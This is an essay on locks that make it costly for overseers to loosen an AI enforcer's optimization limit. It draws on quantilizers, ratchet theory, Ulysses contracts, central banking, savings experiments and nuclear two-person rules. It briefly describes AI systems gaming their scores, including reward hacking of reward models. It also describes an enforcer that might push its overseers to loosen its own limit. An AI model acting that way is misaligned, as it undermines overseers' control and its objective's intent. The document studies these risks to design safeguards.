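# Precommitment mechanisms that make AI safety limits costly to loosen

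## An AI enforcer with limited optimization, and how its limits loosen

An optimization limit is a bound on how hard an artificial intelligence (AI) system searches for the action that scores best on its objective. Designers want such limits because written objectives are seldom complete, and a system that searches hard enough tends to find actions that score well for reasons nobody intended. But whoever has authority over the system can usually change the limit, and sometimes changing it will seem like the obvious thing to do. Precommitment mechanisms are steps those people take in advance to make such a change slower or harder, such as a waiting period or a rule that several separate parties must approve it.

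An enforcer is an AI system with a narrow mandate to prevent certain violations, such as large-scale attacks or forbidden AI development. Its overseers are the people or institutions with authority to change its limits. Nobody has built such an enforcer, but a fairly detailed sketch of one exists.

### The night watchman

The online essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that a leading power, or a coalition of them, build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than any human, to keep the peace while other countries race to build their own. A night-watchman state, an idea the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized, is a government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its own monopoly on force, and does little else. The ASI would fill this minimal role for the whole world. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple, two AI safety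 researchers, were considering a very similar idea in 2022.

The watchman's main duties are to prevent countries from invading each other, prevent large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful ASI that could overpower it. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring people. National police would still handle one-off murders and ordinary disputes. The watchman would need to use surveillance, but only as much as necessary, and either block dangerous AI training runs or audit the resulting systems. It would also improve itself over time so that it could safely let other AI systems become more capable.

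The mandate is narrow for two reasons. The major powers have to accept the enforcer before anyone builds it, and they are more likely to accept a guard than a ruler. A narrow mandate also leaves large questions, such as whether there should be a world government, for people to settle later. The essay departs from this mandate by adding duties to block early claims to territory in space and to prevent extortion in negotiations. A commenter objected that such additions would make the plan fail, since even "keeping the peace" is ambiguous and few major nations would give up invasion as a last resort. The locks in the following sections make most sense for an enforcer with only the core duties, because overseers who disagree about what the enforcer is for will struggle to tell whether a limit is too tight.

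The watchman must also prevent attempts to shut it down or modify its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed on when they created it. This is already a precommitment, but it protects the watchman's aims without specifying how hard the watchman should pursue them. The plan assumes that its builders have basically solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. It includes no optimization limit, which builders less confident in their solution would want.

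The people setting up an AI enforcer would want to limit its optimization even if its mandate were narrow. LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a reference page on a forum for AI safety research, gives the example of an AI system whose only task is to paint one car pink. Because the system can never be certain that it has succeeded, a maximizer would keep spending resources to raise the probability of success, for example from 0.999 to 0.9999. Similarly, an enforcer whose sole aim was to prevent a bioterror attack could always reduce the risk a little further by confining another biologist.

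One way to limit an AI system's optimization is to let it stop at "good enough", which researchers call satisficing. But a satisficer may accept any plan above its threshold, including an extreme one such as building a second AI system that maximizes without restraint.

### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's announcement *New paper* summarizes. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of possible actions with a probability for each. The designers trust this distribution because it reflects, say, how likely a human is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. Lowering q loosens the limit, and as q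 nears zero the quantilizer approaches an ordinary maximizer, confined to actions that the base distribution contains.

What makes the design attractive is a guarantee about harm. Let B(a) be the probability of an action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions below the cut have Q(a) = 0. The actions above the cut had a total probability of q before, and they must now add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q. (An action that straddles the cut gets somewhat less.) For every action, therefore,

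Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the objective fails to count, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality intact, and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a).

The expected cost of using the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. It also doesn't depend on how cleverly the system ranks its options, so it would still hold after an enforcer improved itself, as long as q and the base distribution stayed the same. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cost guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

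Suppose one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is catastrophic. The table shows how the upper limit on the quantilizer's risk of catastrophe rises as q falls. The last column gives the average rank of the action the quantilizer picks, where 100% is the best action available.

| q | Multiplier (1/q) | Highest possible chance of catastrophe per decision | Average rank of the chosen action |
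|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.95% |

Each step down multiplies the ceiling by ten and gains less in rank than the step before. Few overseers would go below 0.1 for the gain in rank alone. They are tempted to loosen the limit because an enforcer faces opponents, and the only plan that stops a skilled attacker may lie in the top thousandth.

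The actual risk may be far below the bound, which the quantilizer reaches only when all the harm is among the top-scoring actions. Unfortunately, that is where we should expect the harm to be. As Gillen (2023) points out in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a search for the highest score is also a search for the option whose score is most inflated, so the actual risk moves closer to the bound as q falls.

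Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee considerably. If an enforcer quantilizes n decisions separately, each can contribute a factor of 1/q, so the probability of a particular sequence of actions can rise to (1/q)ⁿ times its probability under the base distribution. Three decisions at q = 0.1 allow a multiplier of 1,000, the same as one decision at q = 0.001. If the harms from each decision just add up, the expected total is still at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. The (1/q)ⁿ multiplier applies when the harm comes from the combination of actions, as when a series of individually ordinary purchases adds up to a weapon. If the base distribution would produce some disastrous six-step combination one time in a million, then at q = 0.1 the upper bound on its probability is 1, so the guarantee no longer limits it. An enforcer that runs permanently makes far more than six decisions.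 Its designers could quantilize over whole long-term plans instead, but then they would need a distribution of such plans that they trust.

The quantilizer's safety therefore depends on the base distribution, because multiplying its expected loss by ten could be disastrous if that loss is already large. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, requires that human demonstrations of the task have an average loss of at most k on whatever the designers leave out of the objective. The quantilizer's own average loss is then at most k/q. This bound also requires that hidden losses are never negative. Otherwise, the base distribution's average loss may be low only because some ordinary actions do great good that the objective misses, and a quantilizer can lose that good while keeping the hidden harm. Carey proves that when the hidden part of the value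 has no upper or lower bound, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

Carey's post *When to use quantilization* adds the condition that it must be enough to do the task somewhat better than a human would. That may be true of inspecting laboratories, but it is much less clear for stopping an adversary who has their own superhuman AI system. If no action in the base distribution would work, no value of q will help.

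The experimental evidence is thin and comes from toy problems. Carey altered three simulated tasks so that the agent's score differed from the performance the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel but earned its score by leaning forward. Agents that maximized the score gamed it in all three tasks (the robot leaned until it fell over), and quantilizers did better than those agents. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks, and in the hopping task only q = 0.01 gave a substantial improvement over imitation. That last result would have given overseers a respectable reason to loosen the limit on optimization.

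Engineers also cannot simply install a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, said that how to train one is an open problem. A close relative, best-of-N sampling, does exist for language models. A model writes N answers, and the one that a second model, the reward model, scores highest is chosen. N plays the role of 1/q. Because the chosen answer must be one of the N samples, no answer's probability can rise to more than N times what it was, and the same cost bound follows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to stop this procedure from favoring answers that merely exploit the reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a variant in which a single adjustable parameter controls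 the expected number of samples, so loosening the limit only requires entering a larger number. It also discusses how to choose that number to avoid this kind of exploitation.

### How the limit loosens

In a hypothetical case, an attack gets past an enforcer running at q = 0.1, and investigators find that a plan in the top 1% would have stopped it. The overseers can point to the victims and to the setting blamed for their deaths, but not to the catastrophes that the limit prevented, because those did not happen. So they lower q, which loosens the limit.

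Once overseers have loosened the limit, later attacks give them little reason to tighten it again. If no further attack succeeds, the looser setting appears to work, and if one does, the limit still looks too tight. Evidence for tightening it would have to come from harm that the enforcer itself causes, which could stay hidden for a long time. In the table, moving the setting from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the worst-case chance of catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 decisions to 1 in 10,000. At that higher rate, overseers who watched a thousand decisions would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe.

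A series of small steps can hide how far a limit has loosened overall. Suppose q starts at 0.1 and the overseers halve it after each of ten failures spread over some years. Each halving doubles the ceiling, which may be quite defensible just after a disaster. By the end, q is about 0.0001 and the multiplier has risen from 10 to 10,240. Nobody proposed a thousandfold increase, and at each meeting the overseers compared the new setting with the last one, which had become normal by then. This pattern, in which limits loosen after failures and do not recover afterwards, is called a ratchet.

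A commenter on Gillen's post warned that it "will always be tempting" to let an agent optimize a little more, and that people may learn how much is dangerous only after they have passed that point. Gillen replied that his method might help because it derives q from a measurement of how reliable the objective is, and people are less tempted to tamper with a derived number than with one somebody picked. He may be right, but the overseers could still revise the measurement.

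The standard historical model of a ratchet comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, whose 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* is about the growth of the United States federal government. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib, that growth came mainly from World War I, the Great Depression and World War II. In each crisis the government raised taxes, started spending programs and took on regulatory powers. Much of this receded when the crisis ended, but never to the earlier level. Higgs divides an episode into stages: normality, expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and a new normality at a higher level than the first. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* he adds that opportunists inside and outside government play distinctive roles in each stage.

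Higgs also argues that spending figures miss much of the effect. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, published by the Independent Institute, he quotes a biographer of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, on the ambitious young men who served in wartime departments. According to the biographer, they returned to their law offices and classrooms with a taste for power, and with contacts and beliefs that shaped foreign policy for decades. Something similar could happen around an AI enforcer. Once a looser limit lets it catch more violations, other agencies may cut back their own inspections, and restoring the old limit would then leave a gap that did not exist before. This is conjecture, but it would explain why people might defend the looser limit long after forgetting the reason for it.

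The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that defenders of ratchet theories have not identified a mechanism that lets powers rise in an emergency but keeps them from falling afterwards. They are writing about constitutional protections, but the objection applies to Higgs too. They argue that long-run technological and demographic change is a more plausible cause of growing executive power than a string of emergencies. Sweden, a good test case, stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy, as the economist Tyler Cowen noted (quoted in Econlib 2014).

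This is a serious criticism of the history, and Higgs's reply that government has more dimensions than spending only partly answers it. The missing mechanism is easier to identify for the enforcer: people can see failures to enforce but not the harms that the limit averts. Yet the comparison also gives reasons to doubt that a ratchet would occur. A government agency has staff and clients who will fight for it, whereas overseers can restore a value of q immediately if they want to. And if a loosened enforcer did some visible but survivable harm, the same public pressure would push toward tightening. The case for expecting a ratchet is therefore strongest where the harm is rare and very large, because the first clear warning may then come too late to help.

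Posner and Vermeule also doubt that ratchets are always bad, and they have a point here too. If attackers have become permanently more capable, a permanently looser limit may be correct. A lock should therefore let overseers loosen a limit permanently, but make them decide deliberately and not in the week after an attack.

### Loosening and tightening

The asymmetry suggests that a lock should attach an override cost to loosening the limit, which means changing it so that the enforcer optimizes harder. To loosen it, the overseers would have to spend time or money, accept damage to their reputation, or get others to agree. Tightening should stay easy, so that an overseer who notices the enforcer behaving strangely can raise q at once, without anyone else's consent.

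If tightening is easy and every loosening is hard, an overseer who tightens the limit for an afternoon must meet the full override requirements to undo it, and will soon learn not to tighten. One solution is to lock only loosening beyond a baseline limit, the strict setting to which the enforcer returns when a loosening expires. Overseers could then move freely between the baseline and anything stricter. Easy tightening can still do harm, because at q = 1 the enforcer only imitates its base distribution, which is what someone planning an attack would want.

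The lock also has to cover more than q, because other changes can loosen the limit. One is adding riskier actions to the base distribution. Another is splitting one long plan into ten separately quantilized decisions, which at q = 0.1 raises the possible multiplier from 10 to 10 billion even though q stays the same.

Hardly anything has been written about locking an enforcer's optimization limit. The essay on the night watchman proposes protecting the enforcer's aims, but not the strength of its search. Research on mild optimization has mostly concerned how to design the limit and how to keep the AI system itself from escaping it. One goal described on LessWrong, for instance, is a "mildness parameter" that stays stable when a system modifies itself or builds another. Preventing overseers from deliberately changing the parameter is a different problem. The closest discussion of it is a few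 sentences in the comments on Gillen's post. Evidence on whether such locks would hold therefore has to come from people in other fields who have restricted their own future choices.

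## Ulysses contracts: when to bind a later decision, and how tightly

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew stop their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order he gives until the ship has passed. In a Ulysses contract, someone who expects to make a bad request later asks others in advance to refuse it. Psychiatrists use the term for documents in which a patient, while well, agrees to treatment that they may reject when ill.

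In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz explained why a rational person might want to bind a later decision. He showed that people can make the best plan available to them, learn nothing new, and still abandon it because of how they discount the future. If each year of delay reduces an outcome's value by the same percentage, the ranking of two future outcomes never changes as they come closer. Strotz proved that only this pattern keeps plans stable. He supposed that most people instead give extra weight to whatever is near, so their rankings can flip.

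Suppose the overseers of an enforcer count anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Loosening the limit after an attack would bring benefits worth 4 straight away and an expected harm of 6 later. A year before any attack, both lie in the future, so the overseers compare 2 with 3 and decide they would keep the limit. The morning after an attack, the benefits count in full but the harm is still halved, so they compare 4 with 3 and loosen the limit, even though their beliefs about the world haven't changed.

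Strotz described two ways to deal with this. One is to precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for the later self. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to pick the best plan that the later self will actually follow. Builders of an enforcer could use consistent planning too. If they expect q to end up at 0.001 whatever anyone promises, they can refuse to deploy the system until its base distribution is safe enough for a quantilizer at that value. This would be more reliable than a lock, but it may rule out every enforcer that anyone knows how to build.

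Thomas Schelling, also an economist, argued in a 1956 essay on bargaining that negotiators can gain by visibly restricting their own options. The usual example is a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy knows his troops will stand and fight. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) separates this strategic precommitment from the nonstrategic kind, in which a person only wants to control their own later behavior. Unlike Ulysses' ropes, strategic precommitment works only if the other side can see it.

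A lock on an enforcer's limit would both restrain the overseers and reassure rival governments that nobody can quickly make the enforcer search harder. The rivals must see the lock to be reassured, but an attacker who sees it also learns how hard the enforcer will search and roughly how long that limit will last.

### Who holds the ropes

In this analogy, the overseers are Ulysses, because the lock restrains them. The enforcer has the dangerous abilities, but the optimization limit already restrains it. The crew are the people who can refuse the overseers, such as a second official or the holder of a cryptographic key.

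After an enforcer fails to stop an attack, the Sirens' song would be the pressure to loosen its limit. Grief, public anger and fear of being blamed for the next attack would all contribute. The argument for loosening would also be persuasive, because a looser limit might well have stopped the attack. The enforcer might add to the pressure if it is scored on preventing violations, since it would score better with a looser limit, and the overseers may depend on its own account of why it failed.

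Ulysses' crew could refuse his orders to untie him because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the Sirens. Key holders who answer to the same frightened voters as the overseers have no such protection, so whoever designs the lock should look for people at some distance from the pressure. The drawback is that a crew that can't hear would also miss a genuine warning. Ulysses could accept this because Circe had told him exactly what the Sirens would do, nothing he learned while listening could have made it wise to steer toward them, and he knew the danger would end once the ship passed the island. Overseers don't know exactly what pressure they will face, whether they will learn something that justifies loosening a limit, or when the danger will end.

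Spinoza described a version that suits them better. He wrote that kings instruct their judges to disregard even a royal command if it breaks established law. Unlike Ulysses' crew, whose ears were plugged with wax, the judges hear the command and check it against law written earlier.

### Telling pressure from information

Strotz's argument for binding applies to people who change their minds without learning anything. He thought precommitment was fairly rare because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will even give something up to keep their options open. Binding is therefore easy to justify against pressure that overseers can predict, but hard to justify against new information. An enforcement failure brings both, because the deaths create predictable pressure and the attackers have shown that they can do something the enforcer didn't stop.

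Psychiatric contracts override a patient's wishes only when an outsider finds that the patient is no longer legally competent. Nobody can make that finding about a government after an attack. Overseers can instead write a test beforehand, while they are calm, and give it to someone else to apply.

One such test starts from a forecast of how often the enforcer will fail. Suppose the overseers think there is a 10% chance that attackers have outgrown the current limit. Each attempt has a 30% chance of success if they have and a 10% chance if they haven't. By Bayes' rule, one successful attack raises the overseers' estimate that attackers have outgrown the limit from 10% to 25%. Two successes in two attempts raise it to 50%, and three in three to 75%. Each blocked attempt lowers it. The overseers could agree in advance to consider loosening the limit once the estimate reaches 50%.

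This calculation doesn't include the number of dead, though that number would probably determine most of the pressure. An attack that kills thousands and a similar one that kills nobody because the bomb was faulty are equally good evidence that the limit is too tight. But if an attack is larger than the overseers had thought possible, they should revise their estimate of what is at stake. The calculation also includes the blocked attempts, which the overseers could easily forget in the week after a disaster.

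The overseers could also use drills as a test. They would hire a team to try to defeat the enforcer and write down which results would justify a looser limit. If they want to loosen the limit after a real attack that revealed nothing meeting that standard, they are probably responding to pressure.

Both tests fail when something happens that nobody imagined when writing them. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann calls this problem deep uncertainty. She explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) that policymakers often don't know which variables matter, let alone how likely each value is, and can foresee only that something unforeseen will happen. The 30% and the 10% in the example could be badly wrong. Loosening should therefore be easier when the test is passed, but still possible when it isn't.

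It also matters when people write the rules. Strotz trusted people to divide their resources between two distant dates, but much less when one of the dates was today. He would have let a man in the mid-1950s commit to a division between 1960 and 1970, provided the commitment didn't start for a couple of years. By the same reasoning, overseers should adopt a lock well before the enforcer's first serious failure. A lock adopted the week after an attack could easily entrench the looser setting.

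### Binding yourself and binding other people

In his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the philosopher Jon Elster made the Ulysses story into a general theory and applied it to politics. He argued that an electorate that knows it is impulsive can protect itself by giving powers to courts, requiring large majorities for some changes, or leaving interest rates to a central bank. He partly took this back in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), arguing that the people who write constitutions often intend to bind others, such as future majorities. The Ulysses story does little to justify binding others, because Ulysses himself asked to be tied up.

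Elster's objection applies to the enforcer. The officials who adopt a lock may have left office by the first attack, and their successors, who never agreed to it, would have to explain to the public why they can't act.

Strotz offers a possible reply that is clever but not very convincing. He wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared a person's successive selves to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. If that is right, every precommitment binds somebody else, and constitutions only do it on a larger scale. But a person's later self remembers agreeing to the plan and usually shares in the benefits, whereas a government elected on a promise to loosen the limit never agreed to it.

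Lohmann's work suggests a better reply, which is that the makers of an institution often do bind themselves. Central banks constrain the same politicians who created them and could abolish them. Parties that expect to alternate in office have good reason to accept limits on themselves in exchange for limits on the others, because each suffers when another manipulates the economy. An enforcer shared by several governments would fit this pattern, since each would fear what the others might do if its limits were loosened. The argument extends to later governments as long as they still want the others bound. It gives no support to a lock whose makers exempt themselves, and little to one whose makers expect to be gone. Asking each new group of overseers to adopt the lock afresh, in a quiet period, would partly answer Elster's objection.

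### Removing an option or putting a price on it

A hard commitment removes an option, while a soft one attaches a penalty to it. Some economists draw the line differently, counting financial penalties as hard and embarrassment as soft. Julius Caesar made a hard commitment when, according to Seneca, he found letters that would have shown him who had sided with his rival Pompey and burned them so that he could not become angry with the writers. A smoker who tells her friends that she is quitting makes a soft commitment, because she can still smoke but they will tease her for it.

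For an enforcer, a hard lock could mean destroying the only key that can authorize a lower q. A soft lock would leave the key intact, but to use it the overseers would have to lose money or reputation, or go through a difficult negotiation.

In practice, how hard a lock is depends on how much time there is to get around it. Lohmann's example is a country that adopts the US dollar. Its government can always create a new currency, but not within a couple of weeks and not in secret, so it can't devalue by surprise. Likewise, overseers who destroy the key could still build a second enforcer with a looser limit. If that takes a year, the lock is hard for a year, which may be long enough for the worst of the pressure to pass.

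A hard lock is reasonable where no plausible discovery could justify the option it removes. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million catastrophe, the quantilizer's guarantee no longer limits the risk at q = 0.000001, so designers could lock in a minimum q well above that value. Some loosenings between that minimum and the baseline limit will be justified, so it makes more sense to make them difficult than to ban them.

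### How high the price should be

Economists have studied this question most closely for central banks. A government may sincerely want low inflation. But once firms and workers have agreed on wages, the government is tempted to raise employment with unexpected inflation. Workers anticipate this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, presents a model in which a central bank that can't commit itself leaves society much worse off than one that keeps to an inflation target.

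In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This keeps average inflation down, but such a banker also does too little about recessions. Lohmann's 1992 model lets the government override the banker if it accepts a loss. In ordinary times overriding isn't worth the loss, so the strict policy stands. In a severe slump it would be, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just far enough to avoid being overridden. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer 1994) describes the resulting policy as responding proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

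In this model the government never overrides anyone. Key holders might behave like the banker and approve part of a loosening because they expect the overseers to replace them if they refuse outright. They could therefore give way a good deal over ten years without a single override on record.

A severe slump is a good reason to relax monetary policy, so it makes sense for the banker to yield to it. But a severe attack will always bring severe pressure to loosen an enforcer's limit, whether or not the attack is a good reason to do so. Any penalty for loosening has to allow for pressure that may be unjustified.

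The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let s be the true worth of a loosening, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Let b be the extra value that overseers see in it because they are under pressure, and c the override cost. They loosen when s + b is greater than c, or equivalently when s is greater than c − b. Ideally they would loosen whenever s is greater than 0, which happens if c equals b. With b = 3, the results are:

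| Override cost c | Overseers loosen when s is above | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | They make harmful loosenings worth between −2 and 0 |
| 3 | 0 | None |
| 6 | 3 | They forgo useful loosenings worth between 0 and 3 |

So the price should match the pressure. A higher one isn't automatically safer, because it stops the overseers from meeting real needs.

Central banking offers some evidence that a commitment can be too tight. Debelle and Fischer compared how much output countries lost while bringing inflation down. In the early 1980s, West Germany, which had a very independent central bank, lost about 3.6% of a year's output for each percentage point of inflation it removed, while the United States lost about 1.8%. Across the industrialized countries in their data, recessions tended to cause larger output losses where the central bank was more independent. These are correlations among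 a small number of countries that differ in many other ways. Debelle and Fischer point out that a nation that hates inflation may both set up an independent bank and keep inflation low for other reasons. The same problem would arise in judging locks on an enforcer, since cautious overseers would be more likely to adopt a lock and less likely to need it.

Nobody knows b in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and that s could fall anywhere in a wide range. At c = 3, the overseers forgo loosenings worth up to 2 when the pressure is mild (b = 1) and make loosenings worth as little as −2 when it is strong (b = 5). No single value of c avoids both mistakes, but 3, the average of b, minimizes the expected loss. If harmful proposals come up three times as often as useful ones of the same size, the best value of c rises to 4.

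The pressure also tends to grow with the size of the step. In the earlier example, the overseers counted later harm at half its value, so b was half of that harm, or 3 when the harm was 6. A bigger loosening, with immediate benefits of 14 and a later harm of 20, would have a b of 10. Its true value is −6, but the overseers would value it at 4, so a penalty of 3 would not stop them. One remedy is to apply a penalty for each halving of q. The ten halvings described earlier would then carry ten times the penalty of a single one, whether the overseers made them in one jump or over several years.

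So far, the override cost has worked only as a deterrent. If it is also a real loss, such as burned money, a lock can be worse than no lock. Suppose again that b = 3, and that two proposed loosenings are worth 1 and −2. With no lock, the overseers make both, for a total of −1. With c = 3, they make only the good one, but they burn 3 to gain 1 and end up at −2. If the 3 went to someone who could use it equally well, society would gain 1 overall. A fine paid to a partner government is therefore better than a destroyed asset, and delay is a good penalty only when waiting does little damage.

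A penalty that shrinks when the reasons for loosening are good would be better still. Lohmann argues that the penalty for overriding an institution comes mostly from the audiences watching it. A well-informed audience can also decide not to punish. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its target for money supply growth. It explained each miss to a small group of specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation didn't suffer. Voters can punish much more heavily but are worse at telling a good excuse from a bad one. France had tied its currency to the German mark, and German reunification may well have given it a sound economic reason to break the link. Lohmann argues that its government still had to fear voters who would see only a humiliating devaluation.

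After an attack, voters would probably be angrier with a government that kept the limit than with one that loosened it, so the biggest audience would add to the pressure to loosen it. The overseers would instead need to answer to people who understand what q does and who would suffer if the enforcer went wrong, such as technical reviewers and partner governments. This may be hard to arrange. Lohmann thinks international organizations lack attentive audiences, and partly blames this for the International Monetary Fund's poor record of getting borrowers to meet their loan conditions.

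### When people choose their own locks

Much of the experimental evidence on precommitment comes from people trying to save money. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test a locked savings account. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was the only reason to choose it.

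Of the 710 people, 202 accepted, or 28%. After twelve months, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. That came to about 411 pesos, or $8, per person, including those who turned the account down. The bank allowed early withdrawal for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client brought documents as proof. In the first six months, nobody used these exceptions. Most clients also bought a locked money box to which only the bank had the key, although anyone could have broken it open.

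Results varied widely around the averages. Half of the people who opened an account never made another deposit, and only six of the 62 who chose a target amount reached it within a year. These figures appear in *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), a later study of what happens when people set their own penalty for giving up.

The economist Anett John recruited 913 people in low-income neighborhoods, also in the Philippines. She randomly assigned half of them to be offered an account with fixed weekly or twice-monthly deposits. Clients who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid a penalty to charity. Each client chose the penalty when signing up, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on how much they wanted to save. Another quarter were offered a locked account like the one in the earlier experiment, and the rest formed a control group.

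Of the people offered the fixed-deposit account, 27% took it. On average, the group saved 429 pesos more than the control group, compared with 148 pesos more for the locked account. But 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid a penalty, typically about a day's wages. 80% of clients had chosen the lowest penalty available.

John thinks it more likely that the defaulters misjudged themselves than that they were unlucky. On her account, they knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so picked a penalty too small to change their behavior. Of the 63 defaulters, 35 stopped right after their opening deposit. Bad luck would have spread the defaults over the whole savings period, because household emergencies arrived at a rate of about 3% a week in her survey. Her survey measures of self-awareness also support her account, though they are rough, and she discusses other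 explanations, such as overconfidence about future income.

In the terms of the illustration, these savers misjudged b. The same mistake could leave overseers worse off than if they had no lock. Suppose they expect b to be 1, set c at 1, and then find in a crisis that b is 3. A loosening worth −1 now seems to them worth 2, so they override the lock and bear both the harm of the loosening and the override cost of 1.

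Governments differ from small savers in having advisers and legal departments and in deciding as groups, which could make them either steadier or more excitable than one person with a bank account. The experiments also tested whether people would keep up a dull routine for a few months, which is very different from holding firm after a massacre. The sums were tiny, and defaulting was common and did little damage. The average savings gains are therefore almost no evidence of how well a lock on an enforcer would work.

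John's finding about weak penalties probably applies to overseers too, because they have even less experience to draw on than her savers did. Most adults have tried to save before and have some idea how it went, but no overseer has faced the aftermath of an AI enforcer's failure. Officials setting a penalty in a quiet year also have an obvious motive to keep it low, since they may be the ones who incur it.

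Another experiment that John reviews suggests a way around this. Supreet Kaur and colleagues (2015) offered data-entry workers a contract that cut their pay if they missed a daily target. The workers who accepted chose cautious targets for themselves, but the experimenters set the penalty at half of a day's earnings. These workers met their targets 97% of the time. Overseers could similarly choose the baseline limit themselves and let someone outside the government set the penalty for exceeding it.

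## Two-person rules, from nuclear command to AI operators

Another way to make a limit harder to loosen is to require the overseers to get someone else's consent first. The best-documented rule of this kind bars anyone from working alone on American nuclear weapons.

### Who must be present

The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, or with certain components that each military service designates. The rule therefore applies to maintenance as well as launch preparation. Both people must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task and know the safety and security requirements.

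The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets out a procedure for the two-person rule. Commanders mark a "no-lone zone" around the weapon and admit only authorized people. To count as one of the pair, a person must be certified by a program that screens staff for reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, have passed the training, and be assigned to the task. The training ends in a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80%, and staff repeat it every 15 months. Once work begins, the two keep watch until other authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. Anyone who sees a wrong act must step in at once to stop it, then report it.

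The rule is violated when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if they didn't, and whoever notices must report it. Losing sight of a colleague for a moment is allowed if the colleague couldn't have reached anything important, for instance because they were in the lavatory.

Other provisions keep the second person from being a formality. Two people with interim certificates may not form a team, and the guard who controls entry can't act as the partner of someone inside. At some launch sites under maintenance, two combination locks secure an entrance, and no member of the team may know both combinations. A clearance called Sigma 14 covers ways of bypassing a weapon's safeguards, and the Air Force excludes people who hold it from any team with access to a weapon. By the same logic, the engineers who know how to bypass an enforcer's lock should not be among the people who approve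 a loosening.

The two-person rule is easy to confuse with the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon system itself. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines the link as a device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. A two-person rule fails if both people conspire or a thief steals the weapon, but the coded lock still works in both cases. An enforcer would need equivalents of both safeguards, with a rule about who must approve a loosening and software that rejects any change without those approvals, for example by using split cryptographic keys.

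These detailed rules did not prevent a serious failure in August 2007 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Airmen loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for a base in Louisiana. None should have had a nuclear warhead, but six did. The crews who took the missiles out of storage, towed them and loaded them all failed to make the required checks properly, and the bomber's navigator looked only at the side with the missiles without nuclear warheads. The warheads spent about 36 hours outside normal nuclear security before airmen in Louisiana noticed them. Far more than two people had handled the missiles, but each group seems to have relied on the previous one to check them.

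### Always and never

The two-person rule stops one person from acting alone without authorization, but it gives nobody a veto over a valid presidential order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the steps in a nuclear missile launch. The president reads out a code from a card, which proves who is calling but not that the order is wise. A command center converts the order into a short encrypted message containing the codes that unlock the missiles. Underground crews compare part of the message with a sealed card in their safe. If it matches, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together. Their switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both (National Park Service, *Countdown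 to Doomsday*).

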